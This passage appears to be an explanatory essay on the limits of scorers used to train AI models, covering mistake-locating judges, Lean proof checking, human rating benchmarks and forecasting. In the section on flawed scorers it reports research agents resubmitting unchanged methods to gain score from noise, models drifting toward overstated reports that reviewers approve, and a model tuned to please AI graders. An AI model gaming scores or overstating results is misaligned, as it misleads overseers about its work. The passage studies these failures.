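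This gate protects training from the step scorer's errors, but it doesn't catch careless steps in a right answer, because the answer still passes the checker. The rubric reward described earlier does cover those steps, but it requires a judge for every problem.

Judges are still poor at finding mistakes in long tasks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) studied 2,518 runs by AI agents in software engineering, computer use and science. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, then tried to find it. The best result was 26.8% on software tasks and 32.3% on computer use.

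A judge this weak could still be of some use in training. The software runs averaged 28 steps, so a random guess would find the mistake about 4% of the time. If the judge's wrong guesses were spread evenly over the other steps, it would blame the faulty step about ten times as often as any particular sound one. Over thousands of runs, the penalties would then discourage faulty steps more than sound ones.

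Wrong guesses probably fall most often on the command that visibly failed. Rahman and colleagues found that invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but that most of them followed from an earlier error in reasoning or planning. If a judge blames the command, training would teach the agent to avoid failed commands without correcting the bad plan that led to them.

They also trained a small verifier, with 4 billion weights, on the human labels. It located mistakes better than all six larger models, even in scientific work it had not trained on. Using it to choose the best of several runs raised success on a set of computer-use tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%. Models can therefore learn to find mistakes, although this took a lot of human labelling. Training an agent on the verifier's scores would be a harder test than choosing among finished runs, because it would favour whatever kinds of mistake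 the verifier tends to miss.

### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, designers can add a proof checker that catches every invalid step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, with Claude's help, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was written as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

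A model that often reasons badly can still produce a sound proof if a checker tests every step. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. Without a checker, the chance of a fully correct proof is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If a checker tests each step and the model tries again after each failure, it needs about 2,000 tries, and the finished proof has no mistakes. The model is still as unreliable as before, so on questions that no checker covers, it will make the same kinds of mistake and they will reach the user.

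To change the model itself, developers have to use the checker during training. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for puzzles that give some facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or impossible to determine. The model argues for each of the three answers separately and writes Lean proofs for "true" and "false". Training rewards the whole response based on its final answer, and also scores the tokens of each argument separately. A valid proof can therefore earn credit even if the final answer is wrong.

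The method improved average results over the strongest alternative by 1.8% to 6.4%, depending on the model. The third argument, that the facts don't settle the question, has no proof for Lean to check.

The main obstacle to using formal proof more widely is translating claims into formal language. Lean can check that a conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises match what somebody meant. If the translation turns "most birds fly" into "all birds fly", Lean will accept a proof that penguins fly. The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Lean, so mathematicians can confirm that the formal version matches the original. Few claims in medicine, law or politics have an agreed formal version.

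### Work that only people can judge

For open questions, developers usually have to start from human judgements. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, trained models to mark the wrong sentences in answers to everyday questions from a search engine. Their best model reached an F1 score of 0.34. F1 combines the share of the sentences a model marks that are actually wrong with the share of all wrong sentences it marks, so a model with one third on both would score 0.33.

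The first attempt at reinforcement learning made the scorer worse at catching wrong sentences. About 87% of the answers were correct, so calling nearly everything correct earned a high reward. Adding a reward for catching wrong sentences and a penalty for missing them fixed the problem. Even with its low F1, the scorer helped train another model whose answers were correct up to 30% more often.

People's judgements about which research to do are even less reliable. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had safety researchers rate AI-written research proposals. At first, two researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues then had the researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs, and kept only confident judgements with a large difference in score. This left 92 pairs of proposals, and they estimate that people agree with the resulting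 labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time.

With so few pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 points, and nearly all the models were statistically close to guessing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026), Sarah Wang reported that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. These results show no sign of improvement, though the margin is too wide to conclude that models are getting worse.

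The test may understate what both the researchers and the model can do. A commenter on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers in *TASTE* had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that the model used few tokens and could not search the web. Agreement with experts is also an imperfect measure, because the experts may be wrong about which project would succeed.

Models also trail people at writing research proposals. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI proposals with published human work without knowing which was which. The AI proposals came closest to the human ones in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Readers can judge presentation from the text much more easily than expected success, so a reward based on their opinions would improve presentation first.

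### What a flawed scorer teaches

Some research tasks have no clear standard of success, and people misjudge them in consistent ways. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that training on human approval is dangerous for such tasks, because the remaining errors will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

Suppose 80% of a model's reports are sound, 10% contain an obvious error and 10% a subtle one. A reviewer approves all the sound reports, 10% of those with obvious errors and 90% of those with subtle ones. Of the approved reports, 11% contain an error, down from 20% before review. But nine-tenths of the remaining errors are subtle, and further review by the same person will remove them very slowly.

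The result is worse if the error makes a report more attractive, for example by overstating what an experiment found. Suppose the reviewer approves 90% of overstated reports and only 80% of sound ones, and each round of training scales the frequency of each kind of report in proportion to its approval rate. The ratio of overstated to sound reports then grows by a factor of 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 every round. If overstated reports start at about 11% of the total, they make up 57% after 20 rounds. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

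An AI judge can have the same effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not match what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but training against such a grader would tend to produce this behavior.

AI agents can exploit even random error in a score. Chen and colleagues caught their research agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score from noise.

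Developers can watch for these problems by keeping a second measure out of training. If the training score rises and the second measure doesn't, the model is probably just learning to satisfy the scorer. The second measure loses some of its value each time developers use it to choose between models, because they are then selecting for high scores on it. This is why Chen and colleagues used their hidden tests to pick a method and then tested that method with a separate audit.

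Designers can also improve the scorer by splitting a hard judgement into parts that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that current versions of this method can handle evidence whose errors are linked. Suppose ten experiments each have a 20% chance of being misleading. The chance that all ten mislead is about 1 in 10 million if their errors are independent, but it could be as high as 1 in 5 if they all rest on the same doubtful assumption. A reviewer might approve each experiment separately and still be badly wrong about what they show together.

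### Questions whose answers come late or never

Developers can't reward a model for an accurate forecast about 2050 until 2050. They can train it on questions that resolve within weeks, or on past events it hasn't read about, and hope the skill carries over. This should teach the model to use base rates and weigh evidence, but it provides much less practice at judging how trends change over decades. Making many long-range forecasts at once doesn't solve the problem, because a thousand forecasts that all depend on whether one war breaks out provide little more information than a single forecast.

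In philosophy, feedback may never come. Experts still disagree about questions that are more than 2,000 years old, and about what would count as a good answer. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, argues that AI may therefore become competent at philosophy much later than at science and engineering. People would then gain powerful technologies before they understood any better how to use them well. Dai's 2024 post *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares this to the image generators of the time, which could produce impressive pictures of people but often got the number of fingers wrong.

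A common reply is that general skill carries over to philosophy. Philosophers look for contradictions, counterexamples and shifts in the meaning of a word, and a model can practise finding all of these in mathematics and law. Humans offer some support for this, since people can do metaphysics even though it is hard to see how that skill could have helped our ancestors have more children. But because philosophers disagree, it is also hard to say how well people do it.

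The experiments on transfer suggest both sides may be partly right, since corrections spread best between tasks that share a procedure. A model trained on proofs might therefore become good at noticing when a philosophical argument is invalid, but improve much less at judging whether its premises are plausible. The TASTE results favour Dai, because Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models at practical work but were still close to chance at judging research proposals. However, choosing research projects is only loosely related to philosophy.

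Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, built three tests of the kind of argument people use in philosophy and when thinking about the future of AI, where experiments can't settle much. If scores on such tests rise along with scores in mathematics, the reply to Dai will look stronger.

Developers can also reward some parts of good reasoning without knowing the right answer. For example, they can give a model two arguments with the same structure and opposite political conclusions, and take away reward if it calls one valid and the other invalid. This would penalise the model for judging arguments by their political conclusions. A model that rejected every argument would pass, so the training would also need arguments known to be valid.
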